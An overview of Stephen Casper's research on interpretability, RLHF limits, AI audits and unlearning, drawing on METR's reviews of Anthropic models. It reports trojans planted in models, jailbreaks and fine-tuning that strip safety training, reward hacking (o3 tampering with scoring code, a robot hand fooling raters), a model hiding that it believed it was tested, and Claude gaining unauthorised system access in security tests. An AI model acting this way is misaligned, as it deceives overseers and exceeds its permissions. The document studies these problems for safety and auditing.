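# Stephen Casper on practical interpretability, AI audits and the risks of open-weight models

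## Casper's career and his case for practical interpretability, from 2019

Stephen "Cas" Casper is a computer scientist and assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. He works on finding and fixing flaws in AI systems, and on how governments might regulate them. He did his first research in Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard, then interned at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Filan (2023), a colleague there, later interviewed him on the podcast AXRP. Dylan Hadfield-Menell supervised his doctorate in MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. Casper also held a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to his Harvard Kennedy School page, he has never worked for a big technology company or signed a non-disparagement agreement.

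Casper studies neural networks, whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called weights. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, while users reach a closed-weight model only through its developer's service. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people will probably prefer. A tester with black-box access can only send queries and read the outputs; white-box access also lets the tester inspect and alter the weights and internal activity. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove particular knowledge or abilities. Model tampering changes weights or internal activity to bring out behaviour that the developer suppressed. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards this way.

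Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces the outputs it does. Mechanistic interpretability goes further and tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. Casper started out in this field and became one of its critics.

### Early work

Some of Casper's first papers looked for structure in neural networks. One described "frivolous units", neurons that can be removed, or reconstructed from other neurons, with almost no effect on the network. Another, led by Shlomi Hod, grouped neurons into clusters that might act as modules. Casper later used the clustering paper as an example of bad practice because the clusters were judged only by proxy measures. In a theoretical paper known as "Achilles Heels", he argued that even a very capable AI could have stable flaws in its decision-making that an adversary could exploit.

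His work on images led more directly to his later research. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network err, usually with noise too faint to see. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2022), Casper, Max Nadeau, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman used an image generator to make alterations that a person could recognise. If a recognisable patch fools the network, it is a clue to what the network has wrongly learned. Casper, Kaivalya Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell then automated the search for "copy/paste attacks", in which a natural image causes an error when pasted into another picture. Their paper on this won the best paper award at a 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety.

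### The test of usefulness

Also in 2022, Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho, Casper and Hadfield-Menell published *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks. They found that cherry-picked examples were common and that practitioners seldom used interpretability tools. Researchers often treated a hypothesis about a result as a conclusion.

The survey laid the groundwork for a series of twelve blog posts the next year. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, Casper (2023) started from the premise, shared by most safety researchers, that every way of evaluating a system short of deploying it is a proxy. A test set can fail to reveal overfitting, bias or deception, or even reward them, and tools that look inside the model could catch these problems. But although a database of the field already held 5,199 papers, engineers working on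 real systems hardly used any of that research. Casper concluded that interpretability research "is not very productive and may be on course to stay this way", a line he called deliberately provocative.

What would count as productive? Casper ranked three standards of evidence, using the example of a neuron that seems to respond to dogs. A researcher might generate an image that excites the neuron, see a dog in it and stop there, which is intuition. Or the researcher might run photographs through the network and confirm that dogs excite the neuron. This is a real test, but a weak one, since the neuron could be doing something more complicated that merely correlates with dogs. The interpretation earns an engineer's trust only when it does some work, for instance when deleting the neuron changes the network in the way the interpretation predicts. Casper listed three kinds of work that could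 serve as tests:

- predicting how a model will handle new and interesting inputs
- controlling what a model does by guiding edits to it
- replacing a model that does a nontrivial task with a simpler, reverse-engineered program.

He added that a fair comparison should give a method no extra credit for being elaborate. If looking at a few test images reveals the same flaw, the comparison should favor that simpler method.

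To show how rarely papers met this standard, Casper looked at every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference. In his judgement, none of the four tested its method on anything of practical value. The selection rule was fair, but four papers are a small sample from a literature of thousands, and Casper was the only judge. The survey is better evidence for the same point.

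### The charges against mechanistic work

Casper made four criticisms of mechanistic interpretability as safety researchers practised it, the first of which was cherry-picking. A well-known 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues showed clear, striking pictures of what neurons respond to, but pictures for randomly chosen neurons are usually less clear. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested whether such pictures help people predict a neuron's responses, and found that example images from the data set helped more. A commenter replied that the synthetic pictures can show what a neuron responds to when the example images are ambiguous. Casper agreed that they can add something but still wanted them tested on a task.

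His next complaint was that researchers explained small networks on toy tasks that a person could solve with a short program. People use neural networks where nobody can write that program, so success on toy tasks is weak evidence that the methods work in the cases that matter. His third complaint, that the methods scale poorly, follows from this. The hard part of reverse-engineering is finding a good hypothesis about the mechanism, and on a toy task a human expert can supply one. Casper thought that automating this step was the only mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritise. One commenter found that too strict and proposed requiring only that human labour grow much more slowly than the network.

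Finally, the work had not produced tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. Casper also warned about "circuits", the small subnetworks that researchers credit with particular tasks. Other researchers had shown that one can "train" a network to do a task just by deleting weights, so finding a subnetwork that performs a task in isolation does not prove that the full network performs it that way.

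He thought several of the papers he criticised made convincing cases for their mechanisms. He wanted exploratory work to continue, but not as most of the effort.

### Deceptive alignment and trojans

Many researchers justified mechanistic work by pointing to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while people are training or watching it. Casper divided the problem into a trigger that is hard to find during development and internal machinery that produces the bad behaviour once the trigger appears. A trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and ties to a particular trigger, has both parts. Detecting deception is then technically similar, though not identical, to detecting trojans, and researchers can practise on trojans because they know what was planted.

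Casper's favourite alternative to mechanistic interpretability was latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training to make it robust. His position wavers slightly. He wrote that mechanistic tools are "not uniquely" able to fix such failures, but elsewhere in the sequence he wrote that mechanistic interpretability, together with attacks on a model's internal mechanisms, is uniquely equipped to address them. The two statements are compatible if the claim is about access to the model's internals in general, which he later argued outside auditors should have too.

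### The trojan benchmark

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which Casper led, applied the first of his three tests. The team planted 12 trojans in an image classifier and asked whether interpretability tools helped people work out the triggers. They compared nine methods that synthesise images from the network itself. Most other tools explain how a network handles images that someone already has, so they can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of those images.

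In one example, a trojan's trigger is a smiley-face patch and its target class is "bullfrog". The attacker adds the patch to some training images and labels those images as bullfrogs. The network learns to classify any image with the patch as a bullfrog, but performs normally on ordinary photographs. An investigator gives a tool only the target class, and the tool synthesises images that push the network towards "bullfrog". A person who has never seen the trigger looks at these images and tries to pick it out from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

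Casper reported in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the best score was 0.49. That is almost four times the chance rate, but people still missed the trigger about half the time even though the correct answer was among the choices. Three of the four feature-visualisation methods did poorly, as did TABOR, a tool others had built specifically to detect trojans. Showing people the output of all nine methods together gave the best results overall, which supported Casper's advice to combine tools.

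The benchmark is easier than finding a deceptive model's trigger in practice. Every trigger was something a person could recognise and name, which a deceptive model's trigger may not be, and the benchmark supplied a list of eight possible answers, which nobody would have in practice. A failure on it is therefore more informative than a success would be. The team followed up with a public competition, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries by March 2024. One, from Yun and colleagues, set a new record with a fine-tuned generator of feature-level adversaries, developed from Casper's 2022 method.

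### Two challenges, and what the solvers found

Casper also tried the third test, recovering the program behind a network. In February 2023 he trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged others to find the rules and explain the networks' mechanisms. He chose the problems himself so that solvers could not pick their own. Within months, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first and most of the second, spending about 24 working hours on each before writing up their results.

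The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes by their distance from one particular picture of a "1". Images very near or very far from it went into class 1, and those in between went into class 0. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked at a layer of 200 neurons and found that 48 detected resemblance to the "1", 31 detected resemblance to its negative, and 121 did nothing. They checked this account with causal scrubbing, which swaps neuron activity between inputs that are equivalent under the account. If the account is right, the swaps should not change the network's answers. About 93 to 94% of the answers stayed the same. Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but he regretted publishing the picture of the "1" as a hint, because it had let one person find the rule without looking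 inside the network.

The second network, a one-layer transformer, took two whole numbers and output 0 or 1. The hidden rule was a short program with square roots, powers and a remainder, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no trace of it in the network. The network had more or less memorised the shape of the answers on a grid, using two learned filters, and it output 1 when both filters gave a positive result. Its attention mechanism contributed so little that 92.7% of the answers were still correct when it was frozen. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from the weights, because the network had never learned it.

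The solvers did not count this as a loss, because they had explained what the model actually does. Casper agreed up to a point and declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". Casper took the result to show that networks may interpolate between examples where researchers hope to find an algorithm. If so, people may learn nothing about the problem a network solves, even from a perfect account of its mechanism. One tiny transformer cannot establish that in general. The outcome also counts somewhat against Casper, who had expected the challenges to take longer to solve. A commenter defended toy problems as easy places to try out immature methods, and the solvers' quick progress fits that view.

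### The replies

Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood, gave the most substantial answer to the sequence in the comments on its opening post. He wrote that a lack of useful tools today proves little if researchers have a clear plan with some components still missing. He worried more about people working from a rough sense that understanding models must help somehow, which he thought was very common. Casper found the first possibility plausible and asked for an example of such a plan. Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher who had put up money for the challenges, offered Anthropic's work on superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Nanda suggested that nobody could really understand circuits in language models until someone solved superposition.

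Greenblatt shared some of Casper's doubts. He thought the field might already be getting too much effort, and he told Casper to engage with people's actual reasons for doing the work instead of making general arguments. Others objected to Casper's complaint that safety researchers renamed old ideas, such as superposition, and so cut themselves off from earlier literature on "disentanglement". They said a fresh framing can be productive. Casper replied that in this case it had led to confusion and duplicated work.

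By December, others shared these doubts. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between Greenblatt, Nanda and others, opened with the view that current work was far from useful and explained too little of models' performance.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nanda's example could be tested because Anthropic was building a tool for superposition, the sparse autoencoder. It splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. In May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on the method. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* records their wording, and Casper's follow-up post, *EIS XIII* (2024), gives his verdicts on them.

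| Prediction | Probability | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Edits to hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data contained | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through the features that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Showing that the autoencoder strips out abilities it was not trained on | 20% | No |
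| Detecting anomalies without further training | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training on the features | 10% | No |
| Fixing a flaw that the training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Arbitrary edits, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No |

Casper gave each item a probability p, then scored the paper 1 − p points if it did that thing and −p if it did not. The three successes added 0.26 points and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This total equals the number of things done, 3, minus the number Casper expected, 3.74. The paper therefore "underperformed" by less than one item, and Casper had rated every success above 50% and every failure below it. The score is weak evidence, but the pattern of results is more informative, since Anthropic had done the three things that others had already done and none of the seven that would have shown an advantage over existing methods.

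In the same post, Casper wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability work was "safety washing", research that serves a company's reputation more than safety. He pointed to claims, including one in a policy memo, that researchers had solved interpretability. Commenters on *EIS XIII* objected that Anthropic's paper listed its limits and that the false claim came from the investment firm a16z. Casper called these points "basically fair" but thought broad headlines from Anthropic had contributed to the misconception. His evidence shows that somebody oversold the work, but it does not establish what motivated Anthropic's researchers.

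By October 2024 Casper had grown more hopeful. He wrote that the field had "barely" begun to produce useful engineering, citing a study in which concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero helped expert players improve. A prediction market gave a 63% chance that sparse autoencoders or similar tools would beat ordinary methods on a practical task within about a year, and Casper called that estimate too low. He gave a 60% chance that the next big paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would use such tools to fix a harmful behaviour competitively. A DeepMind researcher objected that "the next paper" depends on how a team divides up its results, and advised him to use dates instead.

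Evidence from 2025 mostly went against this optimism. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were clearly worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic methods, found that the autoencoders' features were no better at locating a model's internal variables than the raw dimensions of its activity, though it also reported that other methods did better and that the field had made real progress. A Manifold market on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten items on the May 2024 list within a year resolved "no".

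*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, provided evidence on the other side. They trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams, who were not told the goal, to find it. Three succeeded, with help from sparse autoencoders. This is close to the test Casper had asked for, but because the teams had other tools too, their success does not show how much the autoencoders added.

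### From full explanation to useful tools

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) went further than Casper had, arguing in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole project of mechanistic interpretability rested on a flawed assumption. They noted that DeepMind had made it a lower priority that March. Casper had not given up on the field, and co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda and several Anthropic researchers. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replied to the sceptics that the number of success stories was rising fast.

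Nanda had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but by July 2025 he saw mechanistic work as one useful tool among many. In an interview that month, Wiblin summarised the shift as one from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda's later view is close to Casper's 2023 advice to build a toolbox and judge each tool by what it can do.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move on December 3, 2026. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team was shifting its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. He reported that it had proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, as Casper had expected from his argument about scaling.

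His prediction that the research would stay unproductive has held up less well. Anthropic's researchers have trained tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these tools revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tools did better than those without them. According to Lindsey's December update, Anthropic also runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

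The progress also did not come by the route Casper had singled out, which was to automate the generation of hypotheses about mechanisms. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) takes up that priority and contrasts it with learned translation of internal activity into language, the approach used by the translation tools that Anthropic runs. In January 2026 the agenda's experiments were still proposals.

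## The limits of human feedback and of outside audits, from 2023

Casper's premise that every evaluation short of deployment is a proxy applies to training too. RLHF relies on people's approval, which is only a proxy for what is true or good for them. By 2023 it was the main way to fine-tune chatbots before release. Product teams knew many of its faults, but little public work had described them, so Casper and Xander Davies led 30 co-authors in surveying them.

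### How RLHF works

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the method in three steps. First, people compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to imitate those choices. For a prompt x it gives each answer a score r, and training reduces this loss:

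−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other. In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot itself, which researchers call the policy, to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

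The divergence measures how far the chatbot's output probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because without it, models often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The average loss is lowest when σ of the gap equals 0.6, which puts A's score ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 above B's. These scores correctly reflect the disagreement, but a policy that only maximises reward gives A every time because A scores higher. The penalty can restore some balance. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the best policy gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 0.1. How often B appears therefore depends on β, which is unrelated to the share of raters who prefer B.

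In their survey, Casper and colleagues described the general problem as the majority's view winning when raters disagree. Standard methods treat this disagreement as noise, but in three studies the survey cites, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time.

A 60–40 split can also arise because raters overlook an action's merits. In one of the survey's examples, raters always recognise that an action of type A is worth 1. They value type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they miss its merits and value it at 0. Raters then prefer A in 60% of comparisons, although B's average score is 4. Comparisons record which action raters preferred but not by how much, so the reward model learns the same preference for A whether the raters disagree about values or have missed something.

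### Tractable and fundamental problems

The survey covers 23 problems. Casper and colleagues called 10 of them fundamental, meaning that fully solving them would require a method other than RLHF. They called the other 13 tractable because they thought better practice within RLHF could reasonably deal with them.

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative, biased, careless or malicious raters; raters who see only part of the situation; unrepresentative examples | People cannot judge hard tasks well; models can mislead them; good feedback is expensive; detailed feedback takes more effort |
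| Reward model | Testing it is difficult and costly | A reward function cannot capture one person's values well, let alone a whole society's; the model may learn the wrong pattern; optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking |
| Policy | Unstable training; attacks by users; biases from the starting model; loss of variety | The policy may pursue the wrong goal in new situations; it may have an incentive to seek power |
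| Training both together | Errors that build up as the data shift; overfitting to the reward model | None listed |

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what people wanted. In one experiment, researchers used people's judgements of two-dimensional images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight, where it seemed to be reaching the object. A second camera angle would show that it wasn't, and the survey classes this kind of problem as tractable. Raters can also judge badly when they have all the information they need, and showing them more doesn't fix that. In another study, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. The survey classes this problem as fundamental, and it matters more as models take on work that few people can check.

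The case that RLHF encourages power-seeking was weaker. It rested mostly on theoretical results about optimal agents and on a hypothetical chatbot that steers people away from difficult topics.

Later events supported the warning that models can exploit approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The survey had also warned that developers test a reward model against the same human approval they trained it on, so the model and the test can fail together. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has a similar worry about tests of finished models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to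 game alignment benchmarks.

Newer methods have eased some of the problems. Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, so developers no longer have to keep two networks in step. But it uses the same formula for preferences, and disagreement between raters causes the same trouble. Rewarding answers that a computer can check made a bigger difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, published in January 2025, by using fixed rules to reward correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model partly because of reward hacking. This helps when a program can check work that people cannot judge reliably, but it offers little for open-ended questions. Models can also exploit the program. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the code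 that timed or scored its work.

Casper and colleagues recommended combining RLHF with safeguards that fail in different ways, rather than abandoning it. They admitted that such safeguards may be hard to find because many of RLHF's problems affect machine learning in general. They also wanted companies to disclose how they carry out RLHF so that outsiders could check it.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

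Outsiders checking a model first need to know what to look for. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper and four colleagues studied red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. Earlier automated methods often started with a ready-made classifier, such as one for toxic language, and so relied on someone having already defined the harm. Casper's team began by using the model's internal activity to choose a varied sample of its outputs. People labelled the sample, and the team trained a classifier on the labels. The team then searched for prompts that would produce the harmful outputs.

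They tried this on GPT-3, using 20,000 statements that people labelled as commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither. The method finds harms that nobody had listed beforehand, but people still have to recognise them in the sample, so it has some of the weaknesses of human feedback.

A language model that gives a false answer may still have the right one encoded internally. For *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Kevin Liu, Casper and two colleagues compared language models' factual answers with those of probes trained on the models' internal activity. Some mismatches were confabulation, where the model answered confidently but the probe was uncertain. Others were heterogeneity, where the probe did better on some questions and the model's own answers did better on others. Only a few looked like deception, where the probe was confident of the truth and the model asserted the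 opposite.

Liu's team attributed most mismatches to differences in how a network arrives at its predictions, and found little sign of a hidden intent to be wrong. An auditor who treated every mismatch as a lie would raise many false alarms. The team thought future models might behave in more complicated ways.

Casper also co-wrote a 2023 study of persona modulation, which showed that leading chatbots could still produce harmful answers after safety training.

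### The case for deeper access

Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which companies seldom gave outside auditors. At the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models relied mainly on queries. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper, Kolt and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The paper, which Casper led with Carson Ezell, distinguished five kinds of access.

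| Access | What auditors get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, automate attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of outputs | Use that information to guide attacks |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, without the ability to copy its weights | Calculate which changes to an input cause failures, use interpretability tools, fine-tune the model |
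| White-box | The whole model | All of the above, and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, code, training data, internal test results | Trace problems to data or methods, assess safeguards, design better tests |

Querying a model cannot show that it lacks a behaviour, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If an auditor sends 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure, the failure rate for such prompts could still be as high as 0.03% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 300 failures per million prompts. This limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample. A trojan with one rare trigger phrase would almost certainly stay hidden. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

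With white-box access, auditors rely less on guesswork. They can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, then follow those changes towards a failure. They can fine-tune the model, a form of model tampering, to see whether it has harmful abilities it does not normally show. They can also study its parts separately, whereas an auditor who can only send queries may not know whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A thorough white-box search can still miss something, but auditors can be more confident in a model that withstands stronger attacks.

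The hidden-goal experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues provides some support. The three teams that found the model's secret goal had its weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query it. But that was only one team, and it lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

Companies have good reasons to hesitate, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model and details of training are valuable trade secrets. Casper and colleagues proposed letting auditors work through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights. Auditors could examine more sensitive material in a secure research environment, under legal safeguards like those for auditors in other industries.

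The paper is less convincing on cost. Its best argument is that white-box attacks let auditors find failures with less computing time. That saving may not cover the cost of secure facilities and specialist staff, which small developers would find hardest to afford.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more modestly that auditors should at least have black-box access, which lets them query a system. Queries work on any type of model and carry fewer security risks. They also show how the system behaves, whereas a suspicious pattern inside it may never affect a user. This position is compatible with Casper's paper because it sets only a minimum and leaves open which audits need more access.

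### What evaluators could see in 2026

METR's work with Anthropic shows how access changed in practice. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it relied mainly on queries and on what it knew about earlier models. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information from the developer to be more confident.

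For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received more of that information. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR could query the model for ten business days and read its reasoning, but used its own tests mainly to supplement the company's evidence. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

Outside-the-box access can reveal problems that querying a model would not. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

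An even plainer case came in August. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that while staff were gathering material for METR, they came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR's request for records therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had analysed any of them.

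The same month, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. METR had more access in an earlier review of Opus 4.6, when it also saw a draft internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

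Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Neither a reader of the public report nor an auditor who only sent queries could have learned this.

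Anthropic could have vetoed this review but removed nothing from it. METR had more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and their raw reasoning, and had no right to approve publication. METR cautioned that this pilot could not provide robust accountability.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff moved into its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish without the company's approval, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

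Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

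Greater access had made the evaluators better informed, but the public still had to trust their judgement. Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. The protections in Casper's 2024 paper make this harder, since they keep sensitive material away from outsiders. METR's reviews support only half of that paper's argument. They relied heavily on documents, transcripts and staff, so they provide little evidence of how much auditors gain from access to a model's weights.

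### Reporting audits and products

Casper's 2024 paper also argued that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditors' access and methods. *Audit Cards* (2025), which Leon Staufer led with Casper as a co-author, provides a checklist of what auditors should disclose. They should state who they are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access they had, any conflicts of interest and any outside review of their work. Staufer's team found that existing audit reports were incomplete and inconsistent. METR's October review covers much of the list in its opening notes, including its limited access and Anthropic's right of veto. A checklist makes omissions easier to spot, but companies and auditors can still leave things out.

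*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documents similar omissions in what developers publish about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. It covers 67 deployed systems that met its criteria for agency, and draws on public information and correspondence with developers. Developers generally described what their products could do in detail, but only 13 of the 67 systems (19.4%) came with a formal safety policy, and developers reported outside safety tests for fewer than 10%.

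Staufer led the next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). His team chose 30 highly agentic and widely used products to study each in more depth. Developers disclosed outside testing for 7 of the 30, or 23%, and published no internal safety results for 25. The higher share for outside tests does not show that practice improved, because the new edition left out smaller and emerging systems. Some developers may also run tests they never publish, which would appear as missing in the index.

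## Removing dangerous knowledge from models, from 2023

If an audit shows that a model has dangerous knowledge, the developer must decide what to do about it. In 2023 the usual answer was to train the model to refuse requests for it. In a blog post that December, *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, Casper argued that refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights. A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it processes large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then rewards certain outputs and puts little pressure on the underlying knowledge. Casper cited several studies in which fine-tuning had changed a model's existing abilities only superficially.

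Safety training was easy to defeat. Users kept finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals, and researchers had undone the training by fine-tuning models on as few as ten examples.

Casper wanted developers to "scope" models instead, so that they contain the knowledge needed for their intended use and little else. He used bioterrorism as an example. A properly scoped model should pass a high-school biology exam but fail a test on making pathogens, whatever language the test is in, even when it is jailbroken or lightly fine-tuned. It should be hard to restore the knowledge about pathogens by putting papers in the prompt, and a probe should find no trace of it in the model's internal activity.

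One commenter on the post pointed out that a model might piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that are harmless individually. Another thought a model that had seen only harmless text would be unable to recognise an attempt to misuse it.

### Latent adversarial training

Casper's proposals included latent adversarial training, his favoured alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well on them. It can only fix failures the search finds. The latent version instead searches for changes to the model's internal activity that make it misbehave.

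Suppose one part of a network, f, turns an input x into internal activity, and the rest, g, turns that activity into an output. The desired output is y, and the loss measures how far the actual output is from it. Training then looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

In each round, an inner search holds the weights fixed and looks for the disturbance δ that does the most damage within a size limit ε. An outer step then changes the weights so that the network gives the right output despite δ. The search finds nothing useful if ε is too small, and the disturbance can completely obscure the input if ε is too large.

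The smiley-face trojan from Casper's 2023 benchmark shows why this might help. A search through images would have to find the smiley-face patch itself, while a search through the model's internal activity can directly find a state like the one the patch causes, even if nobody knows the patch exists. But searching internal activity may also turn up states that no real input could cause.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues used the method to remove trojans without knowing their triggers and to defend against types of attack they had left out of training. It usually beat ordinary adversarial training on both new attacks and normal inputs in image classification, text classification and text generation.

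Abhay Sheshadri led the follow-up, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). His team used a targeted version, in which the disturbance pushes the model towards a particular bad behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. Models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than those trained with R2D2, a strong existing defence, and the training needed orders of magnitude less computing. The method helped less against fine-tuning.

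### Checking that a model has forgotten

Unlearning can easily appear to have worked when it hasn't. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained a model to forget Harry Potter and, by their own measure, largely succeeded. Aengus Lynch, Casper and colleagues tested the same model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). They asked about the books in other languages, used jailbreaks, tried to reteach the subject through prompts and fine-tuning, and looked for the knowledge in the model's internal activity. They also gave the model practical tasks, compared it with a model that had only been told to feign ignorance, and checked for damage to its knowledge of similar subjects.

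The model still answered Harry Potter questions about as well as the original, and its internal activity held a comparable amount of that knowledge. The unlearning had also damaged its knowledge of related subjects, which it should have kept.

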